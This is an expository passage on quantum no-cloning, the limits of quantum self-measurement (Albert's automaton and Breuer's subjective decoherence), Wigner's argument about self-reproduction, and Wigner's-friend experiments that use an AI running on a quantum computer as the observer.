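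Ordinary digital memory meets this condition because its designers made the states for 0 and 1 distinguishable. A builder can also design a device to copy |+⟩ and its opposite, (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, but that device will fail on |0⟩ and |1⟩. No device can copy both |0⟩ and |+⟩, even if its builder knows that the original will be one of the two, because those states are not perfectly distinguishable.

A hint about which state the original is in does not help much either. Pati's *Replication and Evolution of Quantum Species* reports a stronger theorem by Richard Jozsa. The theorem applies when the possible states form a finite list in which no two are perfectly distinguishable, and a helper system carries some information about which one the original is in. A device can then make a perfect copy only if it could have made the copy from the helper alone.

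### Imperfect copies and estimates

The quality of a copy is its *fidelity*, the probability that it passes a test for being in the original state. A random qubit has a fidelity of 1/2. A machine that returned the original and a random qubit in random order would achieve a fidelity of 3/4 for each. Bruß, DiVincenzo and colleagues showed in *Optimal universal and state-dependent quantum cloning* that the best machine that treats all states alike achieves 5/6.

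For a machine that receives *M* identical qubits and returns *N* copies, *Unclonability and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2022) gives the best fidelity as

(*MN* + *M* + *N*) / (*N*(*M* + 2)).

| Originals | Copies | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.92 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.99 |

The rows with unlimited copies also give the best fidelity for a written record. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* explains that estimating a state by measurement is the limiting case of making unlimited copies of it. This makes sense because anyone with a written estimate can prepare as many qubits from it as they like. A written record of a single unknown qubit therefore has an average fidelity of at most 2/3, but a hundred qubits prepared in the same way allow a good record.

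A device can sometimes make perfect copies if it is allowed to fail and signals when it does. For a qubit that is in either |0⟩ or |+⟩, Pati's formula limits the average success rate to at most 59%.

### Moving a state and backing it up

Quantum theory does allow a device to move an unknown state, most simply by swapping it with a blank one. *Teleportation*, which Wootters and several collaborators discovered in 1993, moves such a state over a distance.

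1. The sender and the receiver each hold one qubit of an entangled pair.
2. The sender makes a joint measurement on the unknown qubit and her half of the pair. It has four equally likely results.
3. She sends the result to the receiver as two ordinary bits.
4. The receiver applies one of four operations, depending on those bits, and his qubit is then in the unknown state.

The measurement in step 2 removes the state from the sender's qubit, so there is never a second copy. The two bits are not a record of the state, because all four results are equally likely whatever the state was.

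The method in *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (Yamaguchi and Kempf, 2025) comes closer to a backup. It spreads an unknown qubit over any number of "signal" qubits, each entangled beforehand with its own "noise" qubit. Each signal qubit on its own then looks completely random. Together, the noise qubits form a key that can restore the original state from any one signal qubit. Using the key removes the information from the other signal qubits, so only one restored copy can exist at a time. *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will, if encrypted* (2026) reports that the method worked on IBM quantum processors in an experiment with up to 154 qubits.

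Making encrypted copies of a qubit protects a quantum memory against the loss of some of its parts. But the original qubit also looks random while the encrypted copies exist. A machine could store its unknown qubit this way or compute with it, but not both at once.

### Why mixed states offer no way round

The proofs so far concern qubits with a definite state vector. An entangled qubit has a *mixed state* instead, which gives only the probabilities of the results of measurements on that qubit. A qubit prepared at random in one of several states also has a mixed state.

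Barnum, Caves and colleagues, in *Noncommuting mixed states cannot be broadcast*, describe a weaker kind of copying for mixed states, called *broadcasting*. It requires only that each of the two resulting systems, examined on its own, be in the original mixed state. The two systems need not be independent. For example, if we photocopy a sealed lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning, the original and the photocopy each have a 1% chance of showing the winning number, although they always show the same one.

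A device can broadcast either of two mixed states if and only if the states *commute*, meaning that both are probability mixtures of the same perfectly distinguishable states. For example, a qubit state that is |0⟩ with 90% probability and |1⟩ otherwise commutes with one that is |0⟩ with 20% probability and |1⟩ otherwise. A device can broadcast either state by measuring the qubit for 0 or 1 and then preparing two qubits in the state it finds. A slightly noisy |0⟩ and a slightly noisy |+⟩ do not commute, so no single device can broadcast both.

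The proof extends the idea of overlap to mixed states. No physical process, including ignoring part of a system, can reduce the overlap of two states. The two joint output states must therefore overlap at least as much as the two input states, and the states of either output alone must overlap at least as much as the joint states. If the broadcast succeeds, the states of each output overlap exactly as much as the input states, so all three overlaps are equal. A measurement on one output would then have to distinguish the two input states as well as the best measurement on both outputs together. Barnum and colleagues show that this is possible only if the input states commute.

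Adding noise to an unknown quantum state does not make it copyable unless the noise leaves nothing of the state. Requiring the duplicate to be correct only when examined alone does not help either.

### What this means for self-recording

Suppose one of a machine's parts is a qubit in an unknown state. The machine can measure the qubit, which gives it one bit and destroys the superposition. It can also move the state elsewhere or make two imperfect copies. But it cannot write an accurate description of the state into its memory, even if it destroys the original. With such a description, it could prepare as many accurate copies as it liked, which quantum mechanics forbids.

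The machine can, however, record how it prepared the qubit. If it started with |0⟩ and rotated it by 40 degrees, it can store those steps in ordinary bits and repeat them to prepare more qubits in the same state. The record also describes the qubit's present state if the machine has also recorded every later change to it. Measuring an unknown qubit also gives the machine a record of the qubit's new state. If the result is 0, the qubit is now in |0⟩, but its earlier state is lost, as it was with Svozil's three-state machine.

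The no-cloning limit is separate from Breuer's, which does not constrain a technician who examines the three-bit machine from outside. If we replace one of the bits with an unknown qubit, she cannot copy its state even from outside. Barnum and colleagues allow the copying device to use an additional system of any size. Conversely, no-cloning does not prevent copying the states of the original three-bit machine, because all eight are perfectly distinguishable, but an observer made of its first two bits still cannot tell 000 from 001.

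No-cloning also differs from the limit in the classical theory of Gonda and colleagues, where an observer that knows its instrument's exact initial state can learn everything about an object. The no-cloning proof shows that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied even when the blank qubit is known to start in exactly |0⟩.

### Wigner's argument against self-reproduction

Two decades before the 1982 papers, Eugene Wigner came close to the theorem while asking whether quantum mechanics allows living things to reproduce. In an essay of 1961, he described an organism in a state *v* and its food in a state *w*. After reproduction, there are two organisms in state *v* and some leftovers in a state *r*:

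*v* × *w* → *v* × *v* × *r*.

Wigner then compared the number of unknowns with the number of equations. If it takes *N* numbers to describe the organism and *R* to describe the leftovers, it takes *NR* to describe the food. That gives *N* + *R* + *NR* unknowns, but the final state must satisfy *N*²*R* equations. For *N* = *R* = 10, there are 120 unknowns and 1,000 equations, and the mismatch would be much greater for a real organism. Since nobody knows the details of the interaction, Wigner treated it as random and concluded that a solution would be a miracle. He suggested that quantum mechanics might need additional laws to account for life, though Ghirardi notes that Wigner knew the argument was not rigorous.

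Wigner also assumed that any superposition of living states is a living state. With that assumption, linearity would have ruled out his machine without any counting. In a 1998 letter in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, Christopher Fuchs remarks on how close Wigner came to this argument.

Critics mostly attacked the assumption that the interaction is random. In 1965, Mario Ageno pointed out that neutrons multiply in nuclear fission. Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, argued that DNA copies itself indirectly, with each of its two strands serving as a template for the other. The chemistry of templates makes it likely that each strand will produce the other, whereas a random molecule would be very unlikely to produce its partner or be produced by it. Fong added that offspring need not be exact copies, since many changes to a gene have no visible effect.

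Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, objects that Wigner's reasoning would rule out every specialised construction process, including those in factories. An interaction that is rare among all mathematically possible ones can still consist of simple, common steps if a recipe controls their order. She also argues that reproduction does not require copying an exact quantum state. Many states of a collection of atoms count as a living bacterium of a given kind, and the offspring only has to be in one of them.

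### Which quantum systems can reproduce

Marletto's model shows that quantum theory allows self-reproduction. Each organism consists of a recipe and a "vehicle", the rest of the organism. The recipe is a string of qubits, each in |0⟩ or |1⟩, so the vehicle can copy it with the same operation that copies ordinary bits. The vehicle then follows the recipe to build a new vehicle. Recipes for different organisms must be perfectly distinguishable, but the vehicle may use superpositions while it operates.

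Pati and Braunstein's *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor* shows that no finite machine can reproduce every quantum state along with the program for making it. Because the machine copies both, either the states or their programs must be perfectly distinguishable. A qubit has infinitely many possible states, and most pairs of them are not perfectly distinguishable, so the machine would need infinitely many distinguishable programs and therefore an infinite memory. A finite machine can still reproduce any state on a finite list if it has a distinguishable program for each.

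Pati and Braunstein's suggestion that quantum theory may therefore be unable to model a living system does not follow. As Marletto replies, no organism has to be able to reproduce every possible state, and a program of only 30 bits can distinguish about a billion of them.

Marletto argues that even without the quantum limit, an organism could not reproduce accurately by scanning itself and copying what it found. Without a recipe, the copier could not distinguish errors from correct details, so errors would build up over generations. When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA and uses the instructions in it to build the other parts, without recording the state of its atoms.

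## What a quantum system can and cannot find out about itself

The no-cloning theorem limits what a machine can record about an unknown quantum state. If quantum theory also applies to the machine, its records are quantum states too, which can be in superposition and entangled with the things they describe. In 1983, the philosopher David Albert used this to design a machine that can make two accurate predictions about itself that nobody else could make about it. In 1996, Breuer reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that an apparatus cannot find out whether it is entangled with the object it has just measured.

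### Albert's automaton

Albert's machine is a *quantum automaton*, a programmed device whose memory obeys quantum theory. Yurov works through the general construction in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, but a single qubit is enough to illustrate it. This qubit, the object, starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The automaton's *value cell* starts in |0⟩, and its *test cell* starts blank. Everything evolves unitarily, without collapse.

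1. The automaton measures whether the object is 0 or 1 and records the result in the value cell. The object and the value cell are now in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which physicists call |Φ⁺⟩.
2. The automaton performs a *joint test* on the object and the value cell, which asks whether the pair is in |Φ⁺⟩. The pair is in exactly that state, so the answer is certain to be yes and the test leaves the pair unchanged.
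3. The automaton records the answer in the test cell. The final state is |Φ⁺⟩|yes⟩.

The value cell now predicts what anyone would find by measuring the object for 0 or 1, and the test cell predicts the result of repeating the joint test. Both predictions are certain to be right. The value cell matches the object in both terms of the final state, |00⟩|yes⟩ and |11⟩|yes⟩, and the pair is still in |Φ⁺⟩, so repeating the joint test would give "yes" again.

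This is surprising because the two quantities are incompatible. If the object is definitely 0, the pair passes the joint test at most half the time, and if the pair is certain to pass, the object is equally likely to turn out 0 or 1. If an outside observer has a notebook that always matches the object, then the object, the value cell and the notebook are in a state such as (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and the pair passes the joint test only half the time. The automaton avoids this limit because its record of the object is part of the pair being tested.

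The algebra shows the same thing. Quantum theory expresses incompatibility through the *commutator* [*X*, *Y*] = *XY* − *YX*, which plays the part that the Poisson bracket plays in classical mechanics. Let *P* be the object's value and *T* the result of the joint test, and let *G* and *H* be the observer's predictions of them. The errors are *G* − *P* and *H* − *T*. Since *H* is stored outside the pair, it commutes with everything else, and

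[*G* − *P*, *H* − *T*] = [*P*, *T*] − [*G*, *T*].

For an outside observer, *G* is also stored outside the pair, so [*G*, *T*] = 0. That leaves [*P*, *T*], which is not zero. For the automaton, *G* is the value cell, which is part of the pair. The two terms on the right are then equal and cancel, so both errors can be zero at once.

An automaton that knew how the object started could skip the joint test, calculate that the answer would be yes, write that down, and end up in the same state. An outside observer could do this calculation too, but she could not add a matching record of the object's value without disturbing the pair. The automaton's advantage therefore comes from where it keeps its record, not from any special skill at measuring itself.

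### Why the automaton cannot share both facts

The automaton can give anyone a copy of the "yes" in its test cell, because that cell is in a definite state. But if the automaton copies its value cell into an outside observer's notebook, the result is the three-part state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and the "yes" in the test cell is now right only half the time.

The automaton could instead transfer the value cell's state by swapping it with a blank qubit. *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (Brodutch, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of exchange between two observers. The receiver learns what the first observer found, but the first observer loses all memory of it. In Albert's case, the object would now be entangled with the receiver's qubit. If the automaton also gave the receiver a copy of its "yes", both of the receiver's records would be right, but the automaton's own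 "yes" would be out of date. As Yurov notes, another automaton needs a state of its own to do what the first one did.

An outside observer can still confirm that both predictions are right. She can measure whether the object and the value cell match, without learning either value, and then perform the joint test. Neither check disturbs the other. But she learns only what the second prediction is, and knows that the first is correct without knowing what it is.

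Copying the value within the automaton also makes its "yes" unreliable. If the automaton copies the value cell into a spare cell, or turns on a lamp whenever the value is 1, the spare cell or lamp carries a trace of the value, just as the notebook did. The original pair then passes the joint test only half the time. The automaton would have to remove every trace before its "yes" became reliable again.

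### Does the automaton know both values?

Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that we could predict and measure two incompatible quantities in this way, but argues that we could not know both values at once. A reply, *Self-measurement and the uncertainty relations*, traces this objection to the *supervenience* of mental states, the principle that two people can differ in what they believe only if they differ physically. It argues that self-measurement can violate the uncertainty relations even for someone who is as careful about this principle as Monton.

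Much depends on whether the automaton has a definite belief about the object. In its final state, the test cell definitely holds "yes", but the value cell is in neither |0⟩ nor |1⟩. The only definite fact about the value cell is that it matches the object.

Albert later discussed a version of quantum theory in which this account is complete. *The bare theory and how to fix it* describes it as standard quantum mechanics without collapse, but with the usual rule that a quantity has a value only when the state makes that value certain. Under this rule, the value cell holds no particular value, so there is no fact about whether the automaton believes the object is 0 or 1. The automaton is certain to be right even though it has no definite answer. It would be odd to call this knowledge of the object's value, and Monton's conclusion seems correct here.

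Other theories without collapse give definite results. In the many-worlds interpretation, each term of the final state is a separate branch. One branch contains an automaton with the records "0" and "yes", and the other contains one with "1" and "yes". In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, so a value cell that stores its bit in a particle's position holds either 0 or 1. If a definite, reliable record counts as knowledge, the automaton in these theories knows the values in both of its records.

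Even then, the record may not be a memory of what the automaton found in step 1. If the pair were in |00⟩ alone, a joint test that works on every pair would leave it equally likely to be found in |00⟩ or |11⟩. The value cell therefore matches the object's present value, but the test may have changed both.

A stricter standard requires the automaton to be able to act on what it knows. By this standard, Monton is right in all these theories. The automaton can act on either record, but any action that depends on the object's value leaves a trace outside the pair, as the lamp did, and makes the predicted "yes" unreliable.

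Brodutch and colleagues use a much more generous standard, under which an agent with a quantum memory has learned everything about a qubit if someone could rebuild the qubit's original state from that memory. To measure the agent's uncertainty, they consider a second qubit entangled with the first and calculate how much of its correlation with the first the memory takes over. An ordinary measurement for 0 or 1 leaves one bit of uncertainty, while swapping the qubit into memory leaves none.

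However, the no-cloning theorem prevents several agents from sharing the swapped state, whereas any number can share the result of an ordinary measurement. If two agents try to swap with the same qubit at the same time, each is left with at least about 1.08 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the ordinary measurement leaves. Whether an agent knows a state it holds but cannot write down is much the same question Monton raises about the automaton.

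### Subjective decoherence

Breuer's result concerns what an apparatus can find out about the state it shares with an object. Suppose a one-qubit apparatus starts in |0⟩ and measures an object in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. There are two candidates for the joint state afterwards.

- If no collapse occurs, the pair is in the superposition *a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩.
- If a collapse occurs, the pair is in |00⟩ with probability |*a*|² and in |11⟩ with probability |*b*|². This is an ordinary mixture.

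Someone who can examine both qubits can distinguish the superposition from the mixture over many runs. When *a* and *b* are both 1/√2, the superposition is |Φ⁺⟩, so it always passes the joint test, while the mixture passes half the time. The difference comes from *interference*, the combined effect of the superposition's two terms, which the mixture lacks.

Suppose an observer can examine only the apparatus. Any yes-or-no test on a single qubit that has an uncertain result checks whether the qubit is in some state *c*|0⟩ + *d*|1⟩.

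In the mixture, the apparatus is in |0⟩ with probability |*a*|² and then passes the test with probability |*c*|². It is in |1⟩ with probability |*b*|² and then passes with probability |*d*|². The total probability is

|*a*|²|*c*|² + |*b*|²|*d*|².

In the superposition, passing the test leaves the object in a state proportional to *ac*\*|0⟩ + *bd*\*|1⟩, where the stars mark complex conjugates, which have the same size as the original numbers. The probability of passing is the squared length of this vector. Since |0⟩ and |1⟩ are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives

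|*ac*|² + |*bd*|²,

which is the same number. No test on the apparatus alone reveals the difference, so the superposition and the mixture have the same restriction to the apparatus. By Breuer's general theorem, the apparatus cannot distinguish them.

*Decoherence* usually means that interference becomes undetectable because information about the system has spread into its surroundings. Breuer calls his effect *subjective decoherence* because an outside observer could still detect the interference. The apparatus might record a superposition as a mixture every time, and nothing in its own state would reveal the error.

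### Correlations between an observer and an outside system

The limit applies to more than distinguishing a superposition from a mixture. The table compares four joint states that give identical results in every test on the apparatus alone, including a reading that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Joint state of object and apparatus | How often the two match | How often the pair passes the joint test |
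|---|---|---|
| (&#124;00⟩ + &#124;11⟩)/√2 | Always | Always |
| (&#124;00⟩ − &#124;11⟩)/√2 | Always | Never |
| Mixture of &#124;00⟩ and &#124;11⟩ | Always | Half the time |
| Two independent random bits | Half the time | A quarter of the time |

The apparatus cannot distinguish these states, so it cannot measure its own entanglement with the object. It cannot even establish from its present state alone that its record matches the object. This second limit is classical and also applied to the three-bit observer. The plus or minus sign in the first two rows, which belongs to neither qubit by itself, has no classical counterpart.

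*Modified Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2020) combines Breuer's result with the physicist Carlo Rovelli's claim that an observer cannot know its own interactions, and infers that unitary evolution breaks down relative to that observer. But an observer that has been told its own design and the object's initial state can calculate the sign without measuring it, and Breuer's result does not rule this out.

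### Does subjective decoherence explain definite results?

If a superposition looks like a mixture from inside, this may seem to explain why observers see definite results. *Decoherence* makes a similar point about an observer confined to one part of the world. This observer cannot perform the joint measurement that would reveal interference, so everything they can check fits the assumption that the object was already in one definite state. *Decoherence* treats this assumption as justified once the process has become irreversible in practice.

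But *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* argues that equal restrictions do not turn a superposition into a mixture, and disputes Breuer's claim that the observer cannot tell them apart. According to Mayburov's *Quantum Measurements and Information Restrictions in Algebraic QM*, if the pair is in a mixture, the apparatus is in |0⟩ in some runs and |1⟩ in others, whereas if the pair is in a superposition, the restriction to the apparatus is the same half-and-half state in every run. The restrictions agree only as averages over many runs, so Mayburov concludes that the apparatus can tell the cases apart in a single run.

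This conclusion needs another assumption. Breuer's theorem implies that the apparatus cannot distinguish states with equal restrictions, but not that it can distinguish states with unequal ones. In both cases, measuring whether the apparatus's qubit is 0 or 1 gives one of those results, with the same frequencies. The apparatus could tell the cases apart only if being in a quantum state were enough for it to know which state it was in. The objection does show that subjective decoherence cannot explain collapse on its own, because a restriction that is half 0 and half 1 is not a definite result.

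### How both results can be true

Albert's automaton does not contradict Breuer's result, although it seems to. It records that its value cell is entangled with an outside object, but the test cell that holds this record is not part of the entangled pair, just as the technician with a notebook was not part of the three-bit machine.

Breuer's limit returns when we count both cells as the apparatus. The automaton's final state, |Φ⁺⟩|yes⟩, and an equal mixture of |00⟩|yes⟩ and |11⟩|yes⟩ have the same restriction to the two cells, so the automaton cannot tell them apart using only its own present state. It can exclude the mixture only by assuming that the test cell started blank, that the joint test worked as designed, and that nothing has disturbed the pair since. A working test never gives "yes" and leaves the pair in that mixture. The same kind of background knowledge lets a classical observer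 know the complete present state of a system that contains it.

A one-qubit apparatus with no test cell can also find out whether it *was* entangled by running its measurement in reverse, which returns it to |0⟩. If the pair was in |Φ⁺⟩, the object returns to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and always passes a test for that state, whereas an object from the mixture passes half the time. Twenty passes in twenty runs would be strong evidence of entanglement, since the mixture would produce them with a probability of only about one in a million. However, reversing the measurement erases its result, and the evidence concerns a joint state that no longer exists.

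The two results make different assumptions about observers. Albert's result requires the automaton to evolve unitarily throughout. If a collapse in step 1 left the pair in |00⟩ or |11⟩, the joint test would give "yes" only half the time. A further collapse could give the value cell a definite value and make that "yes" unreliable. Breuer assumes only that quantum theory assigns a state to the apparatus and object together, and that the usual rule for restrictions applies. His result is that the apparatus cannot determine from its own present state whether a collapse has occurred, so it holds in either case. An outside observer with enough control over both systems could test for a collapse, as in experiments that treat a very small quantum system as the observer.

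## Artificial intelligences as the observer in Wigner's friend experiments

The observers in Albert's and Breuer's arguments need only one or two qubits of memory. In 1961, Eugene Wigner asked what happens if the observer is a person. In his thought experiment, a *friend* in a sealed laboratory measures whether a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 is 0 or 1. She sees one result, and by the textbook rule the qubit collapses to match it. Wigner stands outside and treats the laboratory as an isolated system, which evolves unitarily. On his description, the qubit and the friend end up in the state

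(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2,

which contains no definite result.

A *superobserver*, someone who can manipulate the whole laboratory as a quantum system, could use many runs of the joint test that Albert's automaton performed to find out which description is right.

Wigner found his own description absurd, because it put the friend "in a state of suspended animation" until he asked what she had seen. He concluded that conscious beings do not obey the linear equations of quantum mechanics. By the late 1980s he no longer believed that consciousness causes collapse.

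### Deutsch's machine observer

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed replacing the friend with a machine that can think as well as a person can. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, restate his proposal in modern terms.

1. The machine measures the qubit and stores the result in its memory.
2. It writes a note certifying that it has exactly one of the two values in mind, without revealing which.
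3. The measurement runs in reverse. The machine's memory returns to its earlier state and the qubit returns to its original superposition, but the note remains.
4. The machine tests whether the qubit is in that superposition.

Deutsch expected the qubit to pass every time, which would show that no collapse had occurred. The machine would then remember having known the value, but not what the value was. Deutsch argued that the machine would have to infer that two copies of itself had existed, one for each value, and had since merged.

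The note must be the same whichever value the machine found. If even the ink differed, the note would carry a trace of the value, as did the lamp that spoiled the automaton's joint test. Wiseman and his co-authors conclude that the note is worthless, because the machine might as well press a button that prints a fixed message.

That goes slightly too far. The machine could check that its memory is no longer blank and write the note only if it isn't. The note would then be evidence that a measurement took place, but not that the memory held only one value. Quantum evolution is linear, so a procedure that writes the same note when the memory holds 0 and when it holds 1 also writes that note when the memory is in a superposition of the two.

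### Why the friend should be a program

To reverse a human friend's measurement, a superobserver would have to undo its effects on every molecule in her body and in the air around her. Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, estimates how well a 4-kilogram cat in a superposition of two places 10 centimetres apart would have to be isolated. Over one second, a change in gravity of about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared would disrupt the interference. The gas around the cat is even more sensitive, and would respond to a hydrogen atom moving by a nanometre on the far side of the Milky Way. Steane concludes that nobody knows whether any technology could isolate such a system.

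A program on a quantum computer avoids most of these problems. The superobserver has to reverse only the program's logical state, and the computer's engineers already isolate the qubits that hold it. Every quantum gate also has an inverse. An ordinary program discards information as it runs, so programmers would first have to rewrite it to keep that information. The superobserver could then undo any part of the program's run by applying the inverse of each gate in reverse order.

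Reversal differs from ordinary deletion, which leaves traces in the computer's surroundings. In *Building a human-like observer using deep learning*, Zeng and Zhang (2025) propose an experiment in which a neural network decides which of its measurement results to report and erases the rest. They simulated it on an ordinary computer. Their design does not run the network backwards, so it does not test what happens to a reversed observer.

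After a complete reversal, the program's memory is exactly as it was before the measurement. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, note that the friend doesn't know what it saw or that a reversal took place. It could learn of the reversal only from outside, for example from a clock that had kept running.

The effects of the friend's actions can outlast its memory of them. *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Wigner sends the friend a message in a superposition of "do nothing" and "apply this operation". The friend reads the message, remembers it, carries out the instruction on a set of bits and sends the message back. Wigner then resets the friend's memory but leaves the bits unchanged. He can do this because the returned message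 still contains the instruction, so resetting the memory loses no information.

Wigner can perform any quantum computation on the bits by repeating these steps, although the friend's own operations are too limited even for general classical computing. Cladera-Rosselló's group demonstrated a simple case with single photons, using one property of each photon as the message and others as the friend's memory and the bits. The results matched the intended states with an average fidelity of about 0.99.

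### Frauchiger and Renner's argument

In 2018, Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner described an experiment with two friends and two superobservers, all of whom use quantum theory to reason about what the others will find. They assumed that quantum theory is correct for every system, including the agents themselves, that an agent can adopt another agent's conclusions, and that each measurement has a single result. These assumptions led to a contradiction, so at least one must be false.

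Steane replies that an agent who reasons from an observation must account for the possibility that someone will later erase it. The inference "I saw 0, so the other result will be 1" is safe only if the record of the 0 survives. *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021) points out another limitation. The argument assumes quantum theory, so a critic can avoid its conclusion by replacing the theory.

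### The Local Friendliness theorem

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, proved a theorem that covers every physical theory. The simplest version has one friend, Charlie. He and a distant experimenter, Bob, each receive one qubit of an entangled pair, and Charlie measures his qubit, getting 0 or 1. Alice, the superobserver, then chooses at random between two settings. In the first, she asks Charlie what he saw and takes his answer as her own result. In the second, she reverses his measurement and makes a different measurement on the qubit herself. Bob also chooses at random between two measurements.

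The theorem relies on three assumptions, which Bong's team together call *Local Friendliness*.

- **Absoluteness of Observed Events.** An event that someone observes is a single real event, and not merely real for that observer.
- **No-Superdeterminism.** The experimenters' free choices are uncorrelated with earlier events, such as Charlie's result.
- **Locality.** A choice made in one place does not affect the probabilities of results at a distance.

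Later papers often combine the last two into one assumption, *Local Agency*.

Write each result as +1 or −1. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be Alice's results with her two settings, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ Bob's with his. Angle brackets stand for the average over many runs. Local Friendliness implies that

−⟨*A*₁*B*₁⟩ + ⟨*A*₁*B*₂⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₁⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₂⟩ ≤ 2.

The proof runs as follows.

1. By Absoluteness, Charlie's result *c* has a single value in every run, even if Alice later erases it. When she asks him, *A*₁ = *c*.
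2. By No-Superdeterminism, *c* does not depend on the settings. We can therefore sort the runs by the value of *c* and consider each group separately.
3. By Locality, Bob's statistics within a group do not depend on Alice's setting, and hers do not depend on his. We can therefore write a list of made-up triples (*A*₂, *B*₁, *B*₂) with the same statistics as the experiment. To make a triple, draw a value for *A*₂, then draw *B*₁ and *B*₂ separately, each with the frequency at which it accompanies that *A*₂.
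4. For each triple, the left side of the inequality is *c*(*B*₂ − *B*₁) − *A*₂(*B*₁ + *B*₂). If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, the first part is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second part is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. No triple exceeds 2, so the average cannot either.

The triples are only a calculating device. Nothing in the proof assumes that a measurement nobody performed had a result.

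Quantum theory predicts a larger total. With the best choice of measurements, each of the four terms contributes about 0.71, for a total of 2.83. This total depends on the reversal, which restores the entanglement between the two qubits. If Charlie's record survived the reversal, the last two terms would vanish and the total would be 1.41.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes the theorem as being as rigorous as Bell's theorem, the best-known result of this kind. Deriving Bell's inequalities requires an additional assumption, such as that hidden properties fix every result in advance. In the simple case above, both theorems give the same inequality. But when Alice and Bob have three settings each, Local Friendliness allows some correlations that Bell's assumptions forbid, according to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026).

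Bong's team confirmed this using pairs of photons, with each photon's path as the "friend" that recorded its polarisation. The team mixed the entangled state with noise. When the entangled state made up 80% of the mixture, the photons violated a Bell inequality but satisfied every Local Friendliness inequality. At 87%, they also violated a Local Friendliness inequality.

Interpretations of quantum theory accommodate the theorem in different ways. Many-worlds, relational interpretations and QBism, which treats quantum states as an agent's personal expectations, all reject Absoluteness. They hold that Charlie's result is a fact only relative to a branch, a system or an agent, respectively. Bohm's theory keeps Absoluteness and gives up Locality. A few physicists would give up No-Superdeterminism, but according to Bong and his co-authors, no such theory yet reproduces all the predictions of quantum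 mechanics. Theories in which large systems collapse by themselves can keep all three assumptions, because they predict that no experiment with a real observer will ever violate the inequality.

### A friend with human-level intelligence

One can deny that a photon's path observes anything, so a violation with photon paths is inconclusive. Wiseman and his co-authors therefore replaced the idea of an observer with that of a thinker. Their version of Wigner's friend is QUALL-E, an artificial intelligence of human ability running on a quantum computer. They prove that the following six assumptions cannot all be true.

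| Assumption | What it means | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A free choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future | Bohm's theory |
| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on physical events in a limited region of space and time | A version of many-worlds with a single non-physical mind |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real without qualification | Many-worlds, relational interpretations and QBism |
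| Friendliness | If a system shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Spontaneous-collapse theories |
| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run one | Roger Penrose |
| Universal quantum computing | It is possible on a very large scale and at high speed | Theories in which thinking causes collapse |

Spontaneous-collapse theories reject Friendliness because the collapses they predict are rare and local, so the computer's error correction would repair them along with its other errors. QUALL-E could then remain in a superposition of two thoughts, and neither would be real in the way that a human's thought is.

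Before the experiment, people would talk with QUALL-E until they were satisfied that it could think as well as they could. In each run, QUALL-E observes a qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message. She either reads the message or returns it unopened, in which case the computer runs backwards for as long as it ran forwards.

Wiseman and his co-authors assume that human-level thought takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, or about 10¹⁹ elementary logic operations. A simple way to make the program reversible is to keep an extra bit for each logic operation. Including the overhead of moving data around the machine, one second of thought requires about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits and 10¹⁴ successive steps. At 189 microseconds per step, the computation would take almost 600 years.

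Better hardware and error correction might make the computer 10,000 to a million times faster. Taking advantage of the AI's structure might speed it up by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000. QUALL-E would reach human speed only if both improvements were at the top of these ranges.

Speed also determines how far away Bob must be, because no signal may pass between him and QUALL-E during its observation and the reversal. Bob could be roughly as far away as the Moon if QUALL-E ran at human speed, but he would have to be hundreds of light-years away at the slower speed.

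*Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, considers the technology needed for the experiment feasible within decades, whereas *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* calls the experiment science fiction for the foreseeable future. The quantum computer is now the main obstacle. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) write in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* that artificial intelligence has advanced remarkably since the proposal, while quantum computers lag far behind.

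The experiment would also need QUALL-E's consent. It might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that reversal would destroy the QUALL-E that made the observation and create another. Wiseman and his co-authors suggest letting it withdraw from any run. They compare the approval process to the one for wiping an ordinary AI's memory.

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, Kent (2023) argues that the proof needs another assumption, because the number of thinking agents might change between phases of the experiment. Kent also doubts that cognitive ability alone justifies treating QUALL-E's thoughts as real, and suggests that the argument needs to appeal to consciousness. Wiseman's team had avoided that term because people disagree about what consciousness means and whether a machine could have it.

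### Simple agents on a quantum chip

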